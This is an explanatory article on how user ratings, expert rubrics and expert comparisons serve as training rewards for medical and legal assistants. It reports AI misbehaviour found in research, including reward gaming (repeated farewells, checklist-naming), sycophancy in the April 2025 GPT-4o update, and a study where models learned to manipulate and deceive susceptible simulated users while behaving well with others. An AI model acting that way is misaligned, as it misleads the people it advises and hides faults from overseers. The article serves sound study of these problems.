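# Expert Rubrics, Expert Comparisons and User Ratings as Training Rewards for Medical and Legal Assistants

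## What a reward signal is and which three a developer can choose from

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text a small piece at a time by predicting what comes next. Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, after which it can continue a sentence but doesn't reliably answer a question. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a large pretrained model, given a half-sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, supplied George W. Bush's name and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Developers next train the model on sample conversations until it responds with answers. They then improve those answers through reinforcement learning, which requires a number for each answer that represents how good it is. This number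 is the reward signal.

A simple program can compute the reward for a sum or a piece of code, but nobody has such a program for answers to "does this lump need a doctor?" or "can my landlord do this?" A developer who wants an assistant to answer those questions well has three main sources for a reward signal. The people who ask can rate the answers (user ratings). Physicians or lawyers can write a checklist of weighted criteria for judging answers to a particular question (expert rubrics), or they can read two answers to the same question and choose the better one (expert comparisons).

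### How a reward changes a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training loop in which the model writes several responses to a question and each response gets a rating from the reward signals. An update to the model then makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely, and the loop repeats with other questions. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on medical questions, sampling 16 answers to each question and scoring all 16 before updating the model.

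Their update method, GRPO, makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for its group of 16, however high or low that average is. Suppose all 16 answers to a question about a drug give the wrong dose. Even a perfectly accurate reward lowers all their scores equally for the dose, so the update changes only the tone, length and layout that still separate them. The reward is also a single number with no reasons attached, so if an answer with a correct dose and a long apology scores above average, training makes both a little more common.

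Gaming, also known as reward hacking, is the general problem of the reward going up when the quality it stands for does not. The model doesn't need to be cunning, because training reinforces whatever earns reward, including things that earn it by accident. Lambert draws the typical curve, in which the training reward keeps climbing while quality, measured some other way, peaks and then declines. He separates this from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. A model that games its reward also scores well on new examples, but the reward is the wrong measure. His examples include long, confident-sounding answers that help no more than short ones would, and rare words that a model repeats because the scoring happens to favor them. Checklists can be gamed too. In the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), naming a checklist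 item without analyzing it earned about a third as much reward as adding real but unrequested material.

### Why advice is hard to reward

In mathematics, the developer compares the model's final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Gunjal and colleagues point out that questions in medicine and similar fields mostly lack answers that are so easy to verify. For example, two replies to a question about stopping blood thinners before surgery may both be accurate but differ in what they leave out, or in whether they refer the person to the surgeon in time.

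The asker can't settle the matter either. Economists call services like this credence goods, which *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines as those where an expert knows more about the quality a consumer needs than the consumer does. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) add that the consumer often can't verify the quality even after buying and using the service, and *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) lists medical and legal advice among the classic examples. This literature is mostly about sellers who overcharge or sell unneeded repairs, which is not an assistant's situation. But an assistant's users have the same difficulty judging quality, which matters here because they are the ones giving the ratings.

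User ratings at the end of a chat also come too early to show whether advice was good, because that depends on what happens after the person acts on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on feedback that simulated customers gave right after the conversation. Satisfaction rose throughout training, but the customers' real benefit fell below zero, which on the researchers' scale is worse than buying nothing. One trained model claimed that two products had a screen resolution that neither had. Language models played the customers in these training runs, so the experiment shows what behavior this feedback encourages, but not how often it would mislead real people. Bad advice is also easier to discover in shopping, because a customer eventually uses the product. A patient who waits out a chest infection on an assistant's advice may recover for unrelated reasons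 and never learn whether waiting was sensible.

Rewarding outcomes may not work well, at least in law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider outcomes a poor measure of quality because strong briefs can lose when the facts are bad or the judge has other preferences, and weaker ones can win when the law clearly favors their side.

### What each signal captures and what it loses

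User ratings come from lay people who ask for advice and lack the training to check whether it is right. Most ratings are thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks, though some products show two answers and ask which is better. Unlike experts, these users know their own situation, so they can tell whether the answer dealt with their worry and whether they understood it. But they don't know whether the dose or the deadline is correct, and a click doesn't record their reasons or what happened next. In OpenAI's experience, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but user feedback can also favor agreeable answers.

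With a rubric, the judgment comes from someone who can check the facts. Han, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace rubrics to educational testing and name four properties that distinguish them from a single overall score: the criteria are written down, organized, split into separate units, and worded so that different graders can check them and reach the same verdict. The physician or lawyer usually writes the criteria before seeing the answers that training will produce, so they have to foresee what a good answer needs and how bad ones go wrong. An answer earns nothing for qualities the writer did not foresee. Yang and colleagues suspect that rubrics therefore miss the tacit part of expertise, such as the strategic sense or persuasive force that an experienced lawyer recognizes in an answer but would struggle to list.

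More of the expert's judgment is lost because a language model, not the expert, marks the answers. This grading model, which papers also call a judge or verifier, decides which criteria each answer meets. In the simplest scheme, the reward is the share of the available points that the answer earned. A physician may write "explains when to seek urgent care" with a particular standard in mind, but the grading model can apply only the written words.

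An expert comparing two answers can react to a fault that nobody would have thought to put in a rubric. Lambert explains that developers collect choices because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. But a choice doesn't record whether the preferred answer won on accuracy or completeness, or by how much. Some developers do ask for the strength of the preference, for instance on an eight-point scale, and Lambert notes that they then reduce it to a win or loss before training.

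A choice between two answers also doesn't show how good a third one is. To score new answers, the developer trains a reward model, a language model trained to give scores that predict which answers people prefer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model stands in for people, so the developer needs far fewer human judgments. Reward models can learn from the choices and ratings of lay users as well as experts, but in both cases they must infer the reasons the raters didn't give.

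### A tenant with court papers

An invented example shows the differences. On Monday, August 3, 2026, someone hands a tenant in California a summons and complaint for eviction. The tenant asks an assistant what to do, and it produces two answers.

The reassuring answer tells the tenant not to panic. It says that most landlords would rather settle, that the tenant has thirty days to respond, and that a friendly letter to the landlord is a good way to do so. The blunt answer offers no sympathy. It says the tenant has ten court days, until August 17, to file form UD-105 with the court. It warns that a letter to the landlord won't count and that the tenant could lose the home by missing the deadline.

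The blunt answer is right. The state's eviction statute (Public.Law, *Code of Civil Procedure section 1167*) allows ten days to respond, not counting Saturdays, Sundays and judicial holidays. Legal Services of Northern California's *I was just served with court eviction papers* tells tenants to start counting the day after the papers arrive. Tulare County Superior Court (2024) warns that calling or writing to the landlord is not enough. A tenant who believed the reassuring answer and filed on September 2 would be sixteen days late. By then, according to California Courts' *What do these papers mean?*, the landlord could have asked the judge for an eviction order without the tenant's input, and the sheriff's notice that follows gives five days to move out.

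If the tenant sees only one answer and rates it that same evening, the reassuring answer will probably get a thumbs-up, and the blunt one a thumbs-down or no rating. Training on those ratings would then make the wrong deadline more common. Showing the tenant both answers might work better, because thirty days and ten days can't both be right, and a frightened tenant may look up the deadline. But the tenant may also just pick the kinder answer.

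A housing lawyer writing a rubric for this question might produce the following.

| Criterion (invented) | Points | Reassuring answer | Blunt answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives ten court days as the time to respond | 5 | not met | met |
| Warns that a letter to the landlord is not a response | 3 | not met | met |
| Names the form to file with the court | 2 | not met | met |
| Acknowledges the tenant's worry | 2 | met | not met |
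| Reward (share of 12 points) | | 0.17 | 0.83 |

That is the right order by a wide margin, and anyone can see how each answer earned its points. But the reward depends on the rubric being accurate and precisely worded. Santa Clara County Superior Court (2026) notes that the deadline was five days for cases that landlords filed before 2025, and a copy of California Courts' *Before you start* still gives the old figure. If the lawyer's rubric dates from 2024, the blunt answer drops to 0.42 because it gives the correct deadline. The old five-day figure would lead a tenant to file early, but an outdated figure that was too long could lead a tenant to file too late. If the lawyer had worded the top criterion loosely, as "mentions that a court deadline applies," the reassuring answer would earn five points for its incorrect thirty-day deadline.

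The same lawyer compares the two answers and picks the blunt one within seconds, which is recorded as "blunt over reassuring." From many such records, a reward model could learn to favor correct deadlines. It could equally learn to favor terse answers, or answers that cite form numbers, if those features usually appear alongside correct deadlines. If both answers had given a deadline of thirty days, the lawyer would still have had to choose one. As Lambert stresses, a preferred answer is only better than its rival and may itself be wrong.

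The comparison has an advantage that the table doesn't show, which is that it can reward qualities the rubric omits. Disability Rights California's *Eviction* explains that a tenant gets more time if the server left the papers with another member of the household, so a very good answer would ask how the papers arrived. A lawyer comparing answers can prefer one that asks this, but the rubric above gives no points for the question.

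### Who judges, in what form, and who applies the judgment

User ratings, rubrics and expert comparisons differ in three separate ways: who judges (a lay user or an expert), what form the judgment takes (a rating, a checklist or a comparison), and who applies that judgment to the answers produced in training.

The last question comes up because there are too many answers for people to score. Gunjal and colleagues had about 20,000 medical questions, so a single pass with 16 answers to each produces 320,000 answers. A physician who spent two minutes on each would need more than 10,000 hours. People can therefore directly judge only the answers they see, and some training methods use those labels without any model in between. A reward model or a grading model has to score the rest, and it makes different kinds of mistakes. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but not very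 biased, while judgments from AI systems are consistent and biased. Random errors tend to cancel out over many answers, but the model being trained can learn to exploit a consistent error.

A reward signal's form and its source can also be varied separately in practice. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) tested rewards on health questions, using physician-written rubrics from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 set of 5,000 health conversations, as the expert standard. In one condition, a language model wrote a rubric for each question from its own draft answer. In another, a model judged directly whether a response matched that draft. The self-written rubrics did better than direct judging on all three models in the experiment, so the form of the signal mattered each time. They also did about as well as the physicians' rubrics on two of the three, which suggests that the source mattered less in those cases,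 though three models is a small sample.

Confusing the judge, the form and the scorer can mislead a developer who is comparing signals. Suppose a team trains one assistant on lay users' choices through a reward model and another on lawyers' rubrics through a grading model, and the second gives better advice. The team changed the judge, the form and the scorer at once, so it can't tell whether it should pay for lawyers, use rubrics or fix a bad reward model.

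## Collecting user ratings and training on them

User ratings are the easiest of the three signals to collect. The developer puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and the product stores the question, the answer and the click. Turning those records into a useful reward is harder, because most people never press either button and the few who do press them for many different reasons.

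### Who clicks

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold on an answer to leave a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that about one message in a thousand gets one. Hearts are more common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often leave them to say goodbye. A visible thumbs button may draw more clicks, but at Meta's rate a legal assistant that gives 10,000 answers a day would collect ten hearts a day and need 27 years to gather the 100,000 that Meta used in training.

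People who rate conversations may also differ from people who don't. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude, and they caution that rated conversations may contain problems more often than conversations in general. They also suggest that as models improve, fewer people have a plain failure to complain about, so conversations with vulnerable users may make up a growing part of the ratings. This is only one possible reason for a trend in their data. If it's right, a developer who retrains every few months on new ratings is learning from a somewhat different group of people each time.

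The timing of clicks can also bias a reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose users often left an early clarifying question unrated, then gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. A reward model trained on those clicks learned to score long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thank-yous and flattery are common, so the reward model learned to score those highly too.

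After Meta trained a model on users' heart reactions, the model asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. This is a bad change for an assistant that gives advice. It may need to ask about kidney disease before it can safely recommend a dose of ibuprofen, or ask how court papers arrived before it can tell a tenant the deadline.

Some people would give better feedback if the product made it easier. *Feedback by Design* (2026) reports interviews with 16 people about what keeps users from giving chatbots good feedback. Its list of barriers comes from 11 experienced users, who worked at large technology companies and universities. A tenant who has received a court summons is unlikely to find giving good feedback easier than they did.

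### What a thumbs-down can mean

A thumbs-down doesn't record why the user gave it. Suppose a patient asks whether to stop a blood thinner before having a tooth out, and the assistant says to keep taking it until the dentist or the prescribing doctor says otherwise. If the patient presses thumbs-down, the answer may have been wrong, or the patient may have wanted a yes or no, found the answer too long, or still been annoyed about the previous reply.

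There is good evidence that users mark down answers they don't want to hear. *WildReward* (2026) describes a dataset built without rating buttons. A model reads the user's next message in a real conversation and assigns it one of five levels of satisfaction, which provides labels for many answers that users never rated. Users often reacted badly even when the assistant had been right to refuse a sensitive request. The researchers corrected those labels, and although there were few of them, the reward model trained on the corrected set did much better on safety tests.

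Meta had the same problem with heart reactions, which users rarely give to refusals. Han and colleagues tried using a small safety classifier to filter out the examples that caused this bias, but saw little improvement. They left the bias in and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it. That approach suits requests an assistant should refuse. But much unwelcome medical and legal advice, such as "You have ten days" or "this needs a doctor tonight", is correct and isn't a refusal, so a safety reward built to catch harmful content won't necessarily favor it.

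Follow-up messages can also be ambiguous. *WildReward* counts a relevant follow-up question as a mild sign of approval because it shows the person is engaged. But after an answer about warfarin, the same question may mean the person didn't understand the answer.

The click can also reflect something other than the answer. In *CharacterFlywheel*, the balance of positive and negative ratings varied a lot between kinds of conversation, so a reward model could predict clicks fairly well by recognizing the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply. Suppose people asking about pregnancy click thumbs-up more often than people asking about child custody. A reward model that has learned this raises the score of every answer about pregnancy. Under GRPO, which compares answers to the same question, this does no direct harm because the increase cancels out. But the reward model has learned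 very little about what makes one answer about pregnancy better than another. *CharacterFlywheel* also reports reward models that put too much weight on the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

Collecting more clicks doesn't fix any of this. Take the two eviction answers from before, and suppose that 40% of the people who rate the blunt, correct one give it a thumbs-up, compared with 80% for the reassuring, wrong one. From ten thousand such clicks, a reward model can estimate both percentages quite accurately and so score the wrong answer higher. A million clicks would make the estimates more precise, but the wrong answer would still score higher.

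*CleanRM* (2026) treats each click as a possibly wrong label of an answer as good or bad, with a probability of error that varies by example. Where that probability is high, a reward model trained directly on clicks memorizes the errors. The error rates generally can't be worked out from the clicks alone. If 40% of raters approve of an answer, it may be a bad answer that 40% misjudged or a good one that 60% misjudged, and the data would be the same. *CleanRM* therefore assumes a small set of verified labels for calibration. In medicine and law, verifying a label takes a physician or a lawyer, so even a system trained on user clicks needs some expert judgments.

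### From clicks to a reward

The most direct method is to train the assistant on the rated answers themselves, without a reward model, so that approved answers become more likely and disapproved ones less likely. But users rate so few answers that developers usually build a reward model.

Han and colleagues describe how Meta built one. They labeled a million conversations 1 if the answer had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. Hearts are so rare that a model trained on the natural mix could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart, so they included extra conversations with hearts to bring these to 10% of the set. They then trained a small language model to read up to ten turns of conversation, the latest question and the answer, and output the probability *p* of a heart.

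The model predicts the probability *p* that an answer will get a heart. Training penalizes it by −ln *p* if the answer got one and by −ln(1 − *p*) if it didn't. For an answer that got a heart, the penalty is 0.11 if the model predicted 0.9 and 2.30 if it predicted 0.1. The trained model's prediction is then used as the reward. Answers without a heart are all labeled 0, from dangerous ones to excellent ones whose readers closed the window without rating them.

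Each click rates one answer, whereas reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same question. Han and colleagues tested how much this difference matters by taking a public set of human choices and keeping only one answer from each pair, labeled as preferred or not. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. However, the test used crowdworkers' choices, so it did not measure the biases in who clicks and when.

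Meta then trained three versions of a larger model that differed only in how much weight the heart reward received. Two other reward models, trained on paid annotators' choices, scored helpfulness and safety. At each step the model wrote four answers and the update pushed it toward the one that scored best. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
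|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 1,000 messages, live users | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 28% at the strongest weight, which is only about one more heart for every 3,600 messages. The helpfulness score fell by 16%. That score comes from another reward model, so the drop doesn't directly show that the advice got worse, but it is a change in the wrong direction.

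The farewells are a clear example of gaming. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart as the average message, presumably because a satisfied person was leaving. The model at the strongest weight learned to say goodbye, and in one conversation it repeatedly said it to a user who was typing gibberish.

However, Meta's reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, even though users had given some of the hearts in its training data to answers they thought were correct. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. A reward like this can make a medical or legal assistant's answers warmer, but it can't be relied on to favor correct ones, such as an eviction answer that gives the right number of days.

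*CharacterFlywheel* reached a similar conclusion. Its predictions of thumbs-up agreed well with its main reward model on which versions of the chatbot were better, but after a failed experiment it stopped using them directly as a training reward. It kept them as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

Strong training on user ratings might teach a model to manipulate users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to spot in a sample of ordinary conversations. Simulated users are easier to figure out than real ones,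 and the researchers chose settings that could be gamed, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

### What lay ratings of legal and medical advice track

In law, *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders et al., 2024) reports three experiments with 288 lay people in the UK. The researchers wrote 18 short questions on traffic, planning and property law, inspired by posts on a Reddit legal-advice forum. ChatGPT answered each question, as did a lawyer who specialized in that area of law. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice. Each participant saw all 18 questions, nine with ChatGPT's answer and nine with a lawyer's.

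In the first experiment, 50 people who didn't know who had written each answer were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers', by 7.23 to 6.74. Another 50 people saw each answer labeled with its source, and the gap narrowed to 7.42 against 7.30, which is within chance. The second experiment repeated the unlabeled condition with 78 new people and found the same preference, though smaller, at 7.08 to 6.82. In the third, 110 people tried to tell the two kinds of answer apart. Given one of each, they would rank the lawyer's as more likely to be from a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

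Schneiders and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether any of the advice was accurate, so their experiments do not show that people prefer wrong advice from a machine to right advice from a lawyer. The answers do disagree in places. One question came from someone whose council had rejected a planned metal fence. The model advised complying with the council and cited planning statutes. The lawyer said that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission unless the property is listed or stands in a conservation area or national park. Someone who followed the model's advice might give up a fence that the law allows.

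It is unclear why the model's answers did better. They were shorter, averaging 124 words against the lawyers' 170, and scored as harder to read. The researchers wonder whether readers mistook difficulty for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge, while language models often sound surer than they should. The findings are limited because the study used only one model and three lawyers, one of whom co-wrote the paper. The team also trimmed some of the lawyers' text, and the participants were not judging advice on their own legal problems.

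For training, it is more useful to compare an accurate and an inaccurate answer from the same model, since the reward has to separate such answers. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues made that comparison in medicine in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), which the journal NEJM AI published as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025).

The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online forum where registered physicians answer the public, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the accuracy of each model answer, and the researchers classed 56% as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. They then picked 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy model answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. Three groups of about 100 people each did a different task with these answers.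 The first group tried to identify who had written each answer and was right about half the time, roughly as often as by guessing. In the second group, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing their source.

| Average rating by lay readers, source hidden | Doctors | Model, high accuracy | Model, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
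| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy answers did about as well as the doctors' on every row except the first, where they did significantly better. This result gave the paper its title. The two columns on the right matter more for a reward signal. Lay readers rated accurate model answers above inaccurate ones, so their ratings seem to carry a little information about accuracy. But they called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, and the trust gap between accurate and inaccurate model answers was about half the gap between accurate model answers and doctors' answers. The difference between accurate and inaccurate model answers may even be chance, because the comparisons Shekar and colleagues report for trust and validity are with the doctors' answers.

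I would not lean hard on the phrase "low accuracy" either.

An answer went into the low group if most of the physicians said "maybe" or worse, so an answer with three maybes and a yes went there even though no physician had called it wrong. The physicians also seem to have known that a model had written the answers. In a side experiment, physicians who knew the source rated the model's answers well below the doctors', while six other physicians who didn't know it saw no significant difference.

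The doctors' replies were also easy to match. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* points out that doctors write on such forums voluntarily and may not be giving their best answers. One reply, on taping fingers for American football, is full of typos and hard to follow. The participants were also only imagining themselves as the patient, so they lacked a real patient's knowledge of the illness and reason to worry.

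### Agreement as a way to earn approval

Agreement reliably pleases people. Sycophancy is a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, in particular agreeing with them against the facts. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) investigated whether it comes from the human choices that developers train on. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the human choice.

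Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which response won, though not always the best, and the choices also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. So in 2023 the evidence pointed to a modest push toward agreement, which a developer could easily make worse by training hard on these choices.

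That analysis didn't account for whether the user was right. If somebody correctly says that a lease requires thirty days' notice, a good answer agrees. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having a model judge whether each of the user's claims was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In three sets of human choices, they measured how much more often people chose the answer that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less.

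The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people compare answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment samples people across five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared where the user was right, as with valid factual claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say people teach models to flatter because they like flattery.

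The results for advice are less reassuring. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena looks most like a product's own ratings, because real users judge answers to their own questions. When a user in Chatbot Arena made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, the more agreeable answer had a slight disadvantage in the same kind of case. The advantage in Chatbot Arena also grew with the stakes for the user, from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes, while in the Anthropic data it shrank. The researchers suspect that the instructions and role given to raters explain these differences. Some categories may be small, since the cutoff for reporting one was 100 pairs. A model did the grading, although it matched the human majority on 92% of the examples the researchers checked.

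Thumbs ratings from real Claude users are consistent with the Chatbot Arena results. Sharma and colleagues identified conversations that risked leaving the user with false beliefs, handing moral judgments to the assistant, or letting it make personal decisions for the user. All three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. In conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened, users marked the assistant down for the harm they had noticed. Ratings were well below average where users had sent messages the assistant wrote or acted on its moral verdicts, and these users often said they regretted it. Ratings were above average where users had come to believe something false.

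Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but healthcare was among the areas where the risk was concentrated. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. A preference like this also doesn't always carry over into training. When the researchers used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick among 32 answers to each prompt, the share of risky answers barely changed.

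### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

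OpenAI describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the assistant's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It adds that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

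The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, where a small share of users got the new model while the rest kept the old one, those with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval, launched the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

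Thumbs data helped to train the model and were also among the measures in the A/B test that cleared it for release. Users who reward flattery in training will probably reward it in the test as well, so the thumbs data in the test could not be expected to reveal a problem that the thumbs data in training had caused. The same caution applies to Meta's finding that its heart-based reward model closely predicted changes in how often live users gave hearts, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot. Users may give hearts to flattery too, so the correlation doesn't show that the model rewards better answers.

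OpenAI's account of the episode doesn't prove that thumbs data make models sycophantic, though people often cite the episode as proof. The company named several changes, described its view as an early assessment, and did not isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, for instance by reporting results from the same update trained without that signal. Other explanations remain possible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, without further training. This doesn't show that memory caused the sycophancy in April 2025, but it does show that factors other than ratings can make an assistant more sycophantic.

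### What developers changed

OpenAI's immediate changes were mostly to testing. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and that behavior problems such as deception or unreliability could block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise how it collects feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

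Long-term satisfaction is a better reward only if people eventually learn that the advice was bad, and a patient who recovers by luck never does. A "long-term" measure may also track only whether people return, which they can do happily even when the assistant is wrong. Meta, for example, preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. Each ten-point rise in the first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

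Other developers have limited what clicks can influence. Meta found that the 0.1 weight increased hearts without visible gaming and with a smaller loss of helpfulness. It also suggested a stricter design, not yet tried, that rewards hearts only when an answer's helpfulness score is already high. An advice assistant could be trained the same way with accuracy in place of helpfulness, so that a warm tone is rewarded only in answers with the right deadline. That would need a reward for accuracy, which clicks can't provide.

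### What users can judge better than experts

There are still good reasons to keep collecting user ratings. Each one costs almost nothing, and they come from the questions people actually ask, with the spelling mistakes, missing facts and mixed-up worries that an expert writing sample questions might not think of. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators following guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. Expert raters also miss some faults because they know the subject too well. For example, a lawyer who reads "file form UD-105 with the clerk" may not realize that the tenant doesn't know what filing means.

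The medical experiment provides some evidence of this. Readers understood the doctors' forum replies noticeably less well than the model's, and a physician checking only for accuracy could easily pass an answer that the patient can't use. A developer could ask lay users separate questions about things they can judge, such as "did you understand this?" and "did this answer your question?", instead of using a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down to rate the advice as a whole.

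Users' written feedback may be more useful than their clicks. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) extracts the feedback users write during conversations and has a model revise its answers using either that feedback or the conversation alone. As its title indicates, it argues that users notice things that models miss. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), a model trained on written comments, without numerical rewards, answered 32.8% of a set of mathematics problems correctly when the comments imitated casual users, up from 27% before training. Comments in the style of a professional reviewer added another 2.5 points. The result carries over to medicine only loosely, because a language model wrote both kinds of comment and a casual remark about a wrong sum is easier to trust than one about a wrong dose.

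User ratings can also help developers notice problems after release. OpenAI drew on user feedback when it identified the GPT-4o problem within two days of the release, although earlier feedback had helped cause it. If answers about one drug or court form suddenly get many thumbs-down ratings, a developer can have a physician or lawyer check whether the answers are wrong or correct but unpopular.

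## Writing expert rubrics and training on them

Expert rubrics take far more work to collect than user clicks. Developers choose questions and have experts write, weight and review the criteria. A grading model then marks the assistant's answers against those criteria, and the developers add up the points and use the total to update the assistant.

### HealthBench and PRBench

Much of the published work on medical rubrics trains or tests on HealthBench. Its rubrics come from 262 physicians in 26 specialties, according to *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026). Each conversation has its own rubric, with about ten criteria per conversation and 48,562 in total. The physicians gave each criterion positive points if it describes something a good answer does and negative points if it describes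 something to avoid.

HealthBench sorts its material by type of situation ("themes") and by type of quality ("axes"), as Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) describe in *Health-SCORE*. The seven themes are emergency referrals, missing context, uncertainty, global health, health data tasks such as summarizing lab results, matching the reader's expertise, and how much detail to give. The five axes are accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Separate scores for each axis let a developer see that a model has become more complete without becoming more accurate, which a single score would not show.

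The nearest equivalent in law is *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), built at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. It has 500 legal tasks with 9,092 criteria, along with 600 tasks in finance. Everyone who wrote a legal task holds a law degree. In 47% of the legal tasks, the question is asked from a non-expert's position, so these tasks are the closest match to an assistant for the public. A typical legal rubric has 17 criteria, and the shortest has ten. In late 2025 the best of 20 models scored 0.50 out of 1 on the legal tasks and 0.37 on the 250 hardest.

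### Choosing the questions

Akyürek and colleagues asked their lawyers for questions that they or other experts would care about, or that clients had sent them, and discouraged anything that read like an exam. Gunjal and colleagues took their 20,000 medical questions from public collections of reasoning problems, and half are about diagnosis. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with certain blood values should receive in the first four hours. A hospital doctor might ask that, but a patient wouldn't. A model could get much better at such questions and still respond badly to a frightened person who leaves out half the facts.

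The lawyers in PRBench were also encouraged to hint at the relevant jurisdiction. This makes a rubric easier to write because eviction deadlines, for example, vary by state. But if every training question names the state, the model is never rewarded for asking which state the tenant lives in. A developer who wants the assistant to ask has to include some questions that omit the state, with a criterion that rewards asking.

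Very easy questions don't help much. Ahmadi and colleagues dropped every question with fewer than four criteria because short rubrics tend to give all the sampled answers the same reward, which leaves GRPO with no training signal.

### Writing, weighting and reviewing the criteria

PRBench's rubric writers followed five rules. Each criterion should be correct, cover only one point, have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on, and contain everything the grader needs. Together, the criteria should cover everything a perfect answer would do without counting anything twice.

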